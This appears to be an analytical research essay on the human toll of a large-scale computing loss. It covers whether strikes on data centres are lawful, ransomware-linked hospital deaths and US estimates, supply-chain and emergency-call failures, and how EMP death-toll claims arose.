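Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that runs an army's AI systems or stores its intelligence would normally qualify, but one that only stores personnel records for park rangers would not, even if the rangers worked for an army department. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

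Iran's stated reason for its strikes is weak under this test. Iranian state television claimed that the Revolutionary Guard attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. An attacker has to determine that role before it attacks, as the analysis in Just Security points out. The American military does buy cloud services from Amazon, but a contract with the owner does not make a particular building a military objective. There was no public evidence that any army was using these sites, and American rules generally require military data to stay on American territory or bases. If no army was using the sites or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

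Russia said that the Ukrainian data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the armed forces. The military analyst Alexei Leonkov said in *Russia's Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine's Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that the strikes would weaken Ukraine's ability to wage war, control drones, and run cyberattacks and scams inside Russia. Running scams against the public is mostly not a military activity, unlike controlling drones, which plainly is. Nhamo notes that Moscow offered no evidence for its claims about intelligence. Moscow's phrase "digital detox" also sounds more like a way to wear down civilians than a military aim.

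The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has set out two rules that make such broad justifications difficult. According to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, Schmitt holds that an attacker must judge each target individually, so finding that one data centre serves the army does not show that another does. He also holds that economic, financial or psychological gains do not count as military advantage. Under this approach, cutting off a country's taxis to make its people tired of the war would not qualify, even if it worked.

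Ukraine has talked of responding in kind, but the law of war restricts reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* explains that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. To justify its strikes, Ukraine must therefore show that each site was a military objective, regardless of Russia's earlier attacks.

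In October, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) took up both countries' claims in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, which examines four questions of international law that the attacks raise. The pro-Russian outlet ANNA News emphasised their doubts about Ukraine. Its article, *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Koleda, 2026), says the two professors hold that Ukraine's strikes may have broken the law because Kyiv had not shown that the sites had military uses. The outlet's loyalties make it a weak guide to their legal argument, and the same lack of evidence would count against Russia's unsupported claims. But a lack of public evidence doesn't settle either case, because legality depends on what the attacker knew when it decided to strike, and armies seldom publish their intelligence.

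Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians from the same racks, and lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian servers. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a military objective, so the attacker need not count that damage, though it must still consider people in the building and nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must weigh harm to the civilian servers against the military gain and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an object. If it isn't, deleting a million people's family photographs might not count as damage, although destroying the drives that held them would.

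If an army keeps copies of its data in several places, destroying one data centre gains the attacker little, so in the Red Cross's view even moderate harm to civilians could make the strike unlawful. An attacker could gain more by destroying every copy at once, but it would still need to justify attacking each building separately. A state that tried to destroy all the world's AI chips could not justify every attack, because many of the chips are used only to run chatbots or rank advertisements in countries that are not at war.

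## How many patients die when hospital computers fail?

Nobody has measured how many people would die if every hospital in a country lost its computers at once. The nearest evidence comes from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays. When ransomware hit American hospitals, about one extra patient died for every 75 older patients who had already been admitted. If every US hospital had a similar outage for 24 days, between 2,400 and 6,000 more older patients might die.

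These figures apply to a general computing loss. The two narrower cases would do less direct harm to hospitals.

### How an outage harms a patient

When a hospital's computers are down, ambulances may have to take patients to another hospital further away. A few extra minutes probably won't matter for a broken hip, but they can for a heart attack. Krebs on Security (2019) quotes a study of people who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest on the day of a marathon. Their ambulances took 4.4 minutes longer than usual, and more of them died within 30 days.

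If the local hospital does admit her, its staff can't open her records or her list of medicines. She may be too confused to tell them that she takes a blood thinner, which could make her bleed dangerously during surgery. They may also not learn of her allergies. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that staff who missed an allergy at admission were unlikely to discover it later on the ward.

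When hospital computers fail, the laboratory may still be able to test a patient's blood, but someone has to phone the result through or carry it to the ward on paper. Laboratory staff also find more samples with the wrong name or number. One clinician reported that results of a blood test for heart attacks came four hours late. Surgeons may be unable to see the patient's scans in the operating theatre. If they postpone the operation, the patient will spend longer in bed and could develop pressure sores. In one group of hip fracture patients, the share with pressure sores rose from 2.1 percent before a cyberattack to 3.1 percent afterwards.

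Patients may lose the alarms they use to call nurses, and some nurses have handed out bells and whistles instead. Staff have described patients dying because the paging system failed and nobody could reach the right doctor.

The danger to cancer patients develops more slowly. Radiotherapy is a series of doses, and a tumour can start to regrow if it is interrupted. At one cancer service, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy fell by 63 percent at the start of an attack. Elsewhere, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

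Straw and colleagues gathered 316 reports of harm, 132 from published studies and the rest from Reddit posts. Some of the posts are anonymous, unconfirmed accounts of deaths. The collection is good evidence of the ways an outage can hurt people, but it can't show how often each kind of harm happens.

### Deaths in attacked hospitals

The best estimate of deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). The paper matched ransomware attacks on about 150 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with patient records from Medicare, the government health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over.

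The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home or died in the previous five weeks. They left out patients admitted during the attack because hospitals under attack turn some people away, which would have skewed the comparison. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked and subtracted the difference they found there.

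The attack raised a patient's chance of dying in hospital by an estimated 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, depending on which hospitals were used for comparison. About 3.7 percent of all patients in the sample died in hospital, so this was a relative increase of 34 to 38 percent. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

The percentage can also mislead, because the people in bed on a given day include many who are seriously ill and staying a long time. The study's unadjusted figures suggest that about 6 percent of them would have died in hospital anyway. Compared with equally sick patients, their risk of dying rose by something closer to a fifth or a quarter.

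An earlier version of McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?* found that deaths rose by 36 to 55 percent in the 31 most disruptive attacks, where hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed planned care. The increase was larger still for Black patients. Deaths rose less, by 13 to 14 percent, among people admitted during the first week of an attack, perhaps because hospitals were sending the hardest cases elsewhere. One of the two main estimates in that version was only 21 percent and narrowly missed statistical significance, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on how the researchers model it.

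The earlier version also found no rise in deaths within 30 days. One explanation is that the attacks hastened the deaths of people who would have died within weeks anyway. Another is that many more patients die within 30 days than die in hospital, which makes a small increase harder to detect. If the first explanation is right, the attacks took fewer years of life than you would expect from the number of deaths.

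The researchers estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients in total, or about one a month. That is small for a whole country, but few hospitals were under attack at any one time.

### What happens at the hospitals nearby

When a hospital is attacked, some of its patients go elsewhere. In May 2021, ransomware disabled four San Diego hospitals that normally handled a quarter of the area's inpatients. The disruption lasted about four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments whose computers were working normally.

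Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 percent, and the typical wait for a treatment room went from 21 minutes to 31. The number of patients who left before seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but stroke patients got their brain scans as quickly as before.

The attack may not have caused all of the extra crowding. Daily visits rose from 218 to 251 during the attack but fell only to 239 in the month after it, and the researchers had no similar city for comparison. Ambulance arrivals dropped back much further, so the attack is a more convincing explanation for their increase. The researchers did not measure deaths.

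Straw and colleagues describe a study by Pham and colleagues that looked at survival near an attacked hospital. Among people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. The drop is alarming, but 4.5 percent could mean one survivor out of 22, in which case a few more survivors would have changed the result a great deal.

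Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. This is consistent with Pham's result, because a delay of several minutes can decide whether someone survives a cardiac arrest but wouldn't affect most people on a ward. A study of all patients could therefore miss the harm. The estimate for the nearest hospitals is also too imprecise to rule out an increase of almost one percentage point in the death rate, which would be serious.

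How well neighbouring hospitals can help depends on where they are. When hospitals were attacked, rural patients had to travel four to seven times as far as urban ones to reach the nearest working hospital. New Mexico has only one Level 1 trauma centre, the highest grade of hospital for severe injuries, so no other hospital in the state could offer the same care when a cyberattack led it to divert ambulances in October 2026 (EMS1, *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances*, 2026).

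Neighbouring hospitals can also fill up. Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire began diverting ambulances on 9 November 2026 and was still doing so in early December. EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reports that Cheshire Medical Center, which had been receiving some of the diverted patients, asked ambulance crews to take less urgent patients elsewhere when it was safe.

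### Why some outages show no rise in deaths

The best-known study to find no extra deaths concerns WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It infected 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared these trusts with uninfected ones. The infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients during the following week and cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments.

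But the researchers counted only deaths in emergency departments. They left out anyone who died on a ward, like the patients in the American study, or who died after an ambulance took them to a different trust. Deaths in emergency departments are also rare. The average trust had 0.3 a day, with a margin of error of 0.1 in either direction, so the study could have missed a rise of about a third. Neprash and colleagues found an increase of roughly that size, so the two results are compatible.

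A researcher stopped WannaCry spreading on the first evening, and the disruption lasted only about a week. Another study of English hospitals, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that trusts hit by WannaCry scored about seven points worse on a standardised index of deaths in 2017. One week of disruption probably didn't cause most of that difference. Trusts with neglected computers may have had other problems that affected their patients.

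The failure of July 2024 was larger but even shorter for most hospitals. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Tully, Rao and colleagues had been checking from outside whether hospitals' internet services were responding, and *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring babies during labour. Most hospital services came back within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days.

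Tully and colleagues measured outages from the internet and did not look at deaths. A service that appeared offline might still have worked inside the hospital, and some internal failures would not have been visible from outside. If the failure did kill people, their deaths would be very hard to find among the thousands of Americans who die on an ordinary day.

Investigating individual cases can uncover deaths that statistics miss. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. It also delayed 1,100 cancer treatments and forced hospitals to postpone more than 1,000 operations, according to Vibe 107.6's *Patient's death linked to cyber attack on NHS, hospital trust says*.

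About a year later, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the trust's investigators found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Staff had linked nearly 600 incidents to the attack and judged that care had suffered in 170 of them, mostly with low harm.

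One confirmed death is probably an undercount. Investigators can link a late blood test to a death that week much more easily than they can link a postponed cancer treatment to a death two years later that might have happened anyway. Hospitals also don't report everything. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes an American count, based on news reports and announcements, that included some attacks missing from federal records.

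### An estimate for the United States

A rough estimate of the extra deaths nationwide is the number of people who die in hospital on a normal day, times the relative increase in deaths, times the number of days the outage lasts.

Neprash and colleagues give average Medicare admissions and death rates in 2019 for about 2,100 hospitals, which works out to roughly 350 deaths a day across those hospitals. McGlave and colleagues counted 163 hospitals as attacked and say these were about 4 percent of the total, which would mean the United States has about twice as many hospitals as Neprash and colleagues covered. Doubling the daily deaths gives around 700 Medicare deaths in hospital on a normal day.

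The relative increase in mortality is 14 percent for patients admitted after an attack began and 36 percent, the middle of the published range, for patients already in the hospital. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures, the outage lasts about 24 days on average.

| Length of outage | Extra deaths at 14 percent | Extra deaths at 36 percent |
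|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 250 |
| 7 days | 700 | 1,800 |
| 24 days | 2,400 | 6,000 |

The lower column is probably more realistic for a long outage, because after the first week or so most patients would be people admitted since the failure. The higher column also applies the 36 percent to patients sicker than the average on which that figure is based. But if deaths rose by 55 percent at every hospital, as they did at those hit by the most disruptive attacks, the toll after 24 days would be about 9,000.

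The 69 to 76 deaths in the American study amount to about one for every two hospitals attacked. At that rate, after allowing for the attacked hospitals being larger than average, an attack on all US hospitals would kill about 1,400 people who were already in hospital. This is within the range estimated for a seven-day outage, but it is only a partial check because both calculations rely on the same study.

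The table leaves out everyone who isn't on Medicare, anyone who dies at home because they can't get care, and cancer patients who die later. It also uses death rates from 2019 and attacks that ended in 2021, and hospitals may depend more on computers now. A fair guess is that a month-long national outage would kill thousands or low tens of thousands of people, far fewer than the billion deaths in the Science Focus scenario.

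### Why a worldwide failure could be worse

In every case above, other hospitals kept working. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took almost all the emergency patients that an attacked hospital lost. If every hospital's computers failed at once, an ambulance crew turned away from one hospital would find the same problem at the next. Ghafur and colleagues calculated that if WannaCry had infected every English trust, emergency departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients that week. They concluded that nobody knows what would have happened to those people.

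Repairs would also be slower. The CrowdStrike failure had a known fix, but someone had to apply it by hand to each affected computer. A hospital hit by ransomware can hire outside specialists and buy new machines, and in the American study patient numbers recovered within about three weeks. After a worldwide failure, every hospital, bank and power company would compete for the same specialists and whatever machines still worked.

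Hospitals also rely on outside companies, as the Synnovis attack showed. A hospital with plenty of nurses and beds could still be unable to treat someone safely without blood test results. The estimate assumes that medicines keep arriving, the electricity stays on and people can still call an ambulance. If any of those failed too, an estimate based on the increases in deaths measured during ransomware attacks would be far too low.

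### How much paper could help

Hospitals switch to paper when their computers fail. During the WannaCry attack, staff wrote notes by hand and reported blood results manually. Hospitals can also postpone routine operations to free staff for urgent cases. One cancer service ranked its patients for chemotherapy by how close they were to organ failure and how much pain they were in.

Some of the scans and procedures lost in an outage may have offered patients little benefit. McGlave and colleagues point to research suggesting that American hospitals overtreat some people. In one study, heart patients admitted while senior cardiologists were away at conferences were less likely to get intensive treatment but no more likely to die.

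Paper systems work better when staff have practised using them. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* explains that hospitals can hold drills in which staff work without the internet or electronic records. After the CrowdStrike outage, staff at Mass General Brigham had to rush to update the electronic records. If the failure were permanent, they would have to keep the paper system going, and find enough paper, for years.

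When computers fail, nurses can still record blood pressure on paper, but staff cannot do a brain scan. Intensive care is especially vulnerable because its ventilators, drug pumps and dialysis machines often depend on networks, and computers calculate many of the doses. If the processors inside those machines also failed, some patients could die within minutes, however well the staff had prepared.

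Hospitals that still keep paper records would lose much less, so the American estimate can't be scaled up to the world by population. The direct harm would probably be greatest in rich countries with highly digital hospitals, although poorer countries have fewer doctors and beds to spare if supplies stop arriving.

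## What would happen to food, fuel, transport and emergency calls?

The estimate of hospital deaths assumed that food and medicines keep arriving and that people can still phone for an ambulance. After a general loss of computing, neither would be certain, even if the power stayed on. Past failures suggest that emergency calls would start failing within minutes and that fuel could run short within days. Famine would take months to develop, and people might prevent it by reorganising farming and transport before the stored food ran out.

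The effects would depend heavily on whether the small processors inside machines also failed. If they kept working, lorries and cranes would still work, but nobody could look up which goods should go where. If they failed, most modern lorries wouldn't start. The machines kept working in the failures described here, so those failures are a guide only to the milder case.

### From port to shop

When a refrigerated container of bananas arrives by ship, crane drivers normally find it using a computer file that lists the position of every container on board. They could unload almost as usual from a printed copy, but otherwise they would have to read the numbers painted on the containers. Terminal software also records where each container is in the yard, which people with clipboards could do slowly.

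With computers disabled, arranging a shipping container's next move would be harder than lifting it. According to Maersk's *2017 Annual Report*, shipping one container can involve up to 30 parties who communicate up to 200 times. A government could suspend customs checks on food, but the haulier would still need to know when a shipment was ready to collect. Without telephones, the haulier might have to send a driver to find out.

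Software at a supermarket's warehouse decides which pallets go to which shop. Without it, staff could send every shop the same mix, but some would get too many bananas and no bread. Shop assistants could write down prices and take cash from customers who had it.

In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya disabled computers across Maersk, a shipping company that by the end of that year carried about a fifth of the world's containers. The software spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* reports trouble at 17 port terminals, some of which had to find extra space for export containers because nobody could open the booking data. The Register's *NotPetya ransomware attack cost us $300m* (2017) put the number of halted terminals at 76, but Maersk ran roughly that many, so 17 is probably closer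 to the number with serious disruption.

Business suffered for about two weeks, and Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. Its chairman later said that volumes had fallen by only 20 percent while staff worked by hand and technicians rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. But Maersk had three advantages that a worldwide failure would remove: its staff could take some bookings over WhatsApp on their own phones, most of the ports and hauliers it dealt with had working computers, and it could buy new machines.

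### Flights and trains

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 disrupted hospitals and led airlines to cancel about 5,000 flights on the first day, under 5 percent of the world's schedule. Delta did much worse than its rivals and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It had aircraft and pilots, but its scheduling software could not keep track of where crews were and which flights they could take. If air traffic control lost its computers as well, controllers would have to ground most flights. Few passengers would die because their flights were cancelled, but some medicines also travel by air.

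A telephone fault can stop trains. On 8 July 2026, incorrect date information spread through the mobile network of Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, after maintenance on the network's timekeeping system (Telstra's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*). Regional trains in the state of Victoria stopped because the fault disabled the train radio and interfered with its backup (Premier of Victoria's *Victoria Expects More Than Compensation From Telstra* (2026)). They resumed at midday the next day. If the world's computing were disabled, railway staff might eventually run a few trains by older methods, such as letting only one train at a time onto a stretch of track, but they would carry much less than usual.

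### Fuel

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 ransomware hit its office computers, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, although it had no evidence that the attackers had reached the controls. It restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

When deliveries stopped for five days, drivers rushed to fill their tanks and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran dry. The lost deliveries alone should not have emptied many stations, because the region also had fuel in storage. Some stations stayed empty after the pipeline restarted, since fuel moves through it at about walking pace. A shortage can therefore begin long before a country has used up its stocks, and lorries carrying food cannot use the fuel that drivers have hoarded in private cars.

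### Emergency calls

On 8 July 2022, an error during an upgrade crashed the central routers of Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company. More than 12 million customers lost service for up to 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's regulator. The failure also cut off an electronic payment service, hospitals and transport companies.

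Many Rogers customers couldn't reach emergency services even where a rival's network was working. A phone that loses its own network should use another for an emergency call, but Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to a network that could not carry the call. Repairs were slow because Rogers' engineers relied on the same network to reach both the equipment and one another, and the company had to send them SIM cards from competitors. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. After a worldwide failure, competitors' SIM cards would not help because their networks would be down too.

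The Australian company Optus had a smaller but deadlier failure on 18 September 2025. Staff made a mistake during an upgrade, and for almost 14 hours many customers could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency number. James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed. Five people had told an Optus call centre that their calls weren't working, but it did not pass on the warnings. Once Optus understood the problem, engineers fixed it within minutes.

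Other networks carried only 66 of the calls. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* explains that some phones took 40 to 60 seconds to switch networks. Callers heard only silence while they waited, and many probably hung up.

The number of deaths is still uncertain. Early reports linked the failure to four, the federal communications department's *Opening Statement* (DITRDCSA) gave three, and Optus later put the number at two. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*, so nobody has established that an answered call would have saved either person. Early counts of failed calls are also unreliable. Optus first told the government that up to ten calls might have failed. After its larger outage in November 2023, the count rose from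 228 to about 2,700 (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*).

Two deaths in 455 failed calls is about one in 230. Australians make roughly 30,000 emergency calls a day, so at that rate a nationwide failure would be linked to about 130 deaths a day. Because this estimate is based on only two deaths, the figure could easily be below 20 or above 400. After its 2026 outage, Telstra checked on 639 people who had tried to call and found seven who needed help, according to Michael West Media's *A year of woe at the telco* (2026).

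During that outage, South Australia Police's *Telstra outage* (2026) advised people in an emergency to find another mobile phone or go to neighbours or local emergency services. If every network failed, another phone would not help. Towns could adapt over the following weeks, for example by posting ambulance crews at known places, but that would do little to help someone who had a heart attack on the first night.

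### How long stocks last

Official figures for stocks are mostly legal minimums, so actual stocks can be higher, or lower after a crisis. The International Energy Agency requires its member countries, most of them rich, to hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Much of it is crude oil, which lorries cannot use until it has been refined, and refineries depend on computers. Pakistan, which is poorer and not a member, requires its fuel companies to hold 20 days' supply.

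The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world's grain stocks equal about 30 percent of a year's use, or nearly four months. China holds about half of the wheat stocks. Switzerland requires companies to store at least three months' supply of staples such as rice and sugar. India is poorer, but its rules call for 41 million tonnes of wheat and rice each July, about nine months' supply for its ration shops. Most of those shops check customers' identities electronically, so staff would need to go back to paper lists before handing out the grain.

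Stocks of medicine vary more. France requires makers of important medicines to keep about two months' supply, and Finland requires three to ten months' supply of many drugs. Clinics in many poor countries run out of some medicines even in ordinary years, so they would have little in reserve.

### Feeding people after a loss of industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group co-founded by engineer David Denkenberger, studies how people could eat after a global catastrophe. Its work on the loss of industry assumes that electricity fails, usually because of an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a cyberattack. That scenario is harsher than the one here, in which farmers could still run electric pumps if the controls worked.

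*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) uses global farming data to model how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. Without those inputs, average yields in the model fell by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48 percent once stocks had run out. Parts of Europe and America lost up to 75 percent. African yields fell least, because many farmers there already use few of these inputs.

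The first year is milder largely because farmers still have diesel. World diesel stocks would cover a little over a year of farm work, but only if farmers got nearly all of them. Spare nitrogen fertiliser would meet only about 12 percent of a year's needs. The researchers assign petrol to essential transport, but most lorries burn diesel and would need some of the farmers' supply. The model also leaves out seed supplies, and farmers who buy new hybrid maize seed every year might have nothing suitable to plant. The real losses could therefore be larger than the model estimates.

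In an earlier paper, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues assume a larger fall in yields, of 60 percent, to pre-industrial levels, but are more hopeful about hunger. They calculate that farms could still meet 115 percent of human food needs if people halved food waste, stopped feeding edible crops to animals and stopped making biofuel. Farmers would plough with cattle and plant more beans, which add nitrogen to the soil. Clearing forests or extracting food from leaves could provide more.

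Food would be very unevenly spread. The paper estimates how long stored food would last on a nearly vegan diet with little waste, and how much each continent could then grow per person. Its figures imply that each person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day.

| Continent | Months of stored food | Kilocalories grown per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 13.2 | 7,400 |
| North America | 9.7 | 5,500 |
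| Europe | 6.9 | 1,300 |
| South America | 5.0 | 3,300 |
| Asia | 3.4 | 2,200 |
| Africa | 1.7 | 1,800 |

Cole and colleagues propose closing the gaps by moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, in wind-powered ships if necessary. They think other foods would probably make this unnecessary. If those foods failed and neither people nor grain moved between continents, there would be too little food for about 440 million people. Even more could go hungry, because sharing Europe's food equally would give each person 1,300 kilocalories a day, and nearly everyone there would slowly starve.

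Even this estimate assumes that people had already cut waste and stopped feeding grain to livestock, which they might not do in time without preparation. Farmers would have to learn within weeks which animals to slaughter and what to plant. The paper notes that people would need these instructions beforehand, since telephone and internet service could fail along with industry. A companion paper, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), finds that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter and basic medical care in the short and medium term.

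These papers calculate what is technically possible, and Cole and colleagues explicitly leave economics and politics for later work, which is a large omission. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that governments might ban food exports out of fear, which could cause hunger even while the world still had enough food. Most city dwellers have never farmed by hand, and many of the 1.4 billion cattle are dairy cows that have never pulled a plough. The papers also come from a small group of researchers who often write together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They make a good case that a loss of industry need not starve most of humanity, but they give much less reason to think that an unprepared world would manage to prevent it.

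### Which harms grow steadily and which jump

Deaths from failed emergency calls would begin at once and rise roughly in proportion to the length of the outage, or perhaps more slowly as towns found other ways to summon help. The amount of food spoiling in the wrong warehouses and the cost of idle aircraft would also grow each day.

Shortages, by contrast, often do little harm until stocks run out. A lorry runs normally until its tank is empty. Someone with type 1 diabetes can live normally until their insulin runs out, but may then die within days or weeks. Where a country's pharmacies draw on the same two or three months of stock, many patients would run out at about the same time. Hunger would rise sharply once stored grain ran out, which would take less than two months in parts of Africa and much longer in North America. A missed delivery of fertiliser would do most of its harm at the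 next harvest.

A fuel shortage would probably come first and hasten the others, because lorries without diesel couldn't take stored grain to cities. Governments could delay the later shortages by reserving diesel for farms and food deliveries in the first days, before drivers emptied the pumps. If engineers restored most computers within a week or two, few countries would reach those later shortages.

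## What do studies of electromagnetic pulses and solar storms say about deaths and recovery?

No country has ever lost all its computers at once, so writers usually take estimates of the death toll from studies of the electromagnetic pulse (EMP). An EMP is a burst of electromagnetic energy, for instance from a nuclear explosion at high altitude, that can damage electronics and power grids. Real blackouts have caused roughly 11 deaths per million people in an outage of about a day and 900 per million in one lasting months. These rates are far below the best-known claim about EMPs, that one could kill up to 90 percent of Americans within a year, a figure that first appeared in a novel.

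### Why EMP stands in for a loss of computing

*Assessing the Risk of Catastrophic Cyber Attack* (Frankel, Scouras and De Simone, 2015) compares an EMP with a very large cyberattack because both strike the electronic systems that society depends on. Frankel and Scouras had worked for the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2001. The Commission studied electricity, telephones, banking, food and transport together, which few other studies have tried. Researchers at RAND have considered an EMP as a last resort against a rogue AI, though they judged it a poor option.

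The comparison is imperfect because an EMP does two kinds of damage. Its first pulse lasts a tiny fraction of a second and can ruin computers and control equipment. A slower pulse, lasting up to a few minutes, then drives currents through long power lines. Those currents can overheat transformers, the large machines that raise and lower voltage.

A geomagnetic storm, in which the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, has only the slow effect. After a bad one, your laptop would still work, but you might have no power to charge it. Destroying the world's chips would disable the laptop itself, though the power might stay on.

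Most of the deaths in EMP and solar storm scenarios come from losing electricity. Pumps stop delivering water, insulin spoils in warm fridges, and people overheat or freeze in their homes. Destroying chips would not necessarily cause any of this. An EMP would also leave some computers working. Frankel and colleagues explain that some devices would fail immediately while similar ones nearby survived, and that nobody has enough data to predict which.

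### Where the 90 percent claim comes from

In July 2008 William Graham, the chairman of the EMP Commission, testified to the House Armed Services Committee (transcript published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman who had long worried about EMP, said he had read an advance copy of William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP shuts down the whole country. A year later, 90 percent of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic.

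"We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied. He said there was no experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, but that Americans had once lived without it. Ten percent of the population would be 30 million people, which he said was "probably the range where we could survive as a basically rural economy".

Graham mentioned no model or study of deaths. He reasoned that without modern infrastructure, the country could support about as many people as it did when it was rural. The number fits 1860, when the United States had roughly 31 million people. But much of the Midwest was not yet farmland then, so the land could have fed more people. Cole and colleagues estimate that North America could feed more than twice its present population even at pre-industrial yields.

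Graham's guess could still be right if food stopped reaching cities. He and Bartlett agreed that an average city has about three days' food, and people could starve in Chicago while grain sat in silos in Iowa. But the death toll would then depend on transport, water and public order, and Graham's comparison with a rural past can't be used to estimate how quickly lorries could start running again.

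Later accounts gradually stopped mentioning the novel. Woolsey (2015), in *Heading Toward An EMP Catastrophe*, told the Senate that the Commission had warned of up to 90 percent deaths. Woolsey had run the CIA, so this sounded like an official finding. The advocacy group High Frontier's *First Truths* (2016) still named the novel when it retold the exchange. Graham and Pry (2017), in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack*, repeated the 90 percent figure in a statement to the House. Their footnote quotes Graham's 2008 answer but describes Bartlett's question only as whether "such high fatalities" were possible. By 2019, an article in The National Interest, *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019), treated the commissioners' testimony as part of the Commission's official findings.

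Peter Pry, the Commission's chief of staff, made a similar claim about Puerto Rico at a 2017 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, soon after Hurricane Maria had knocked out the island's power. He said most of its people would die if they spent a year without electricity or outside help.

### The EMP Commission and the power industry

The EMP Commission's own reports were more careful. Its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2004) warns that failures in power, telephones, fuel and food could make one another worse and might eventually have "irreversible effects on the country's ability to support its population". The report's overview gives no death toll.

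Frankel and colleagues say that the Commission considered a catastrophe possible, and likely enough to justify protecting the grid, but never predicted one. They also reject a claim that it had expected two-thirds of Americans to die. When the Commission asked two teams to estimate the economic damage from the same attack, their answers differed almost tenfold, and nobody found out why. Given that disagreement, a precise estimate of deaths would have been of very little use.

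The main challenge to the Commission's fears came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit whose members supply about 90 percent of US electricity. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate, Horton (2019) described EPRI's modelling of the slow pulse. Depending on where the explosion happened, hundreds or thousands of transformers would carry unusually strong currents, but only 3 to 14 would be at risk of overheating, because the pulse would end before most of them got hot enough. By contrast, Graham and Pry cite an estimate that an EMP could damage about 365 large transformers and leave 40 percent of Americans without power for 4 to 10 years.

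In its full study two months later, EPRI (2019) concluded that an EMP could black out a region but not the whole country. It expected power to return about as quickly as after other large blackouts, provided that utilities had protected their equipment against the fast pulse. That condition is important because a grid without the protection could take longer to recover.

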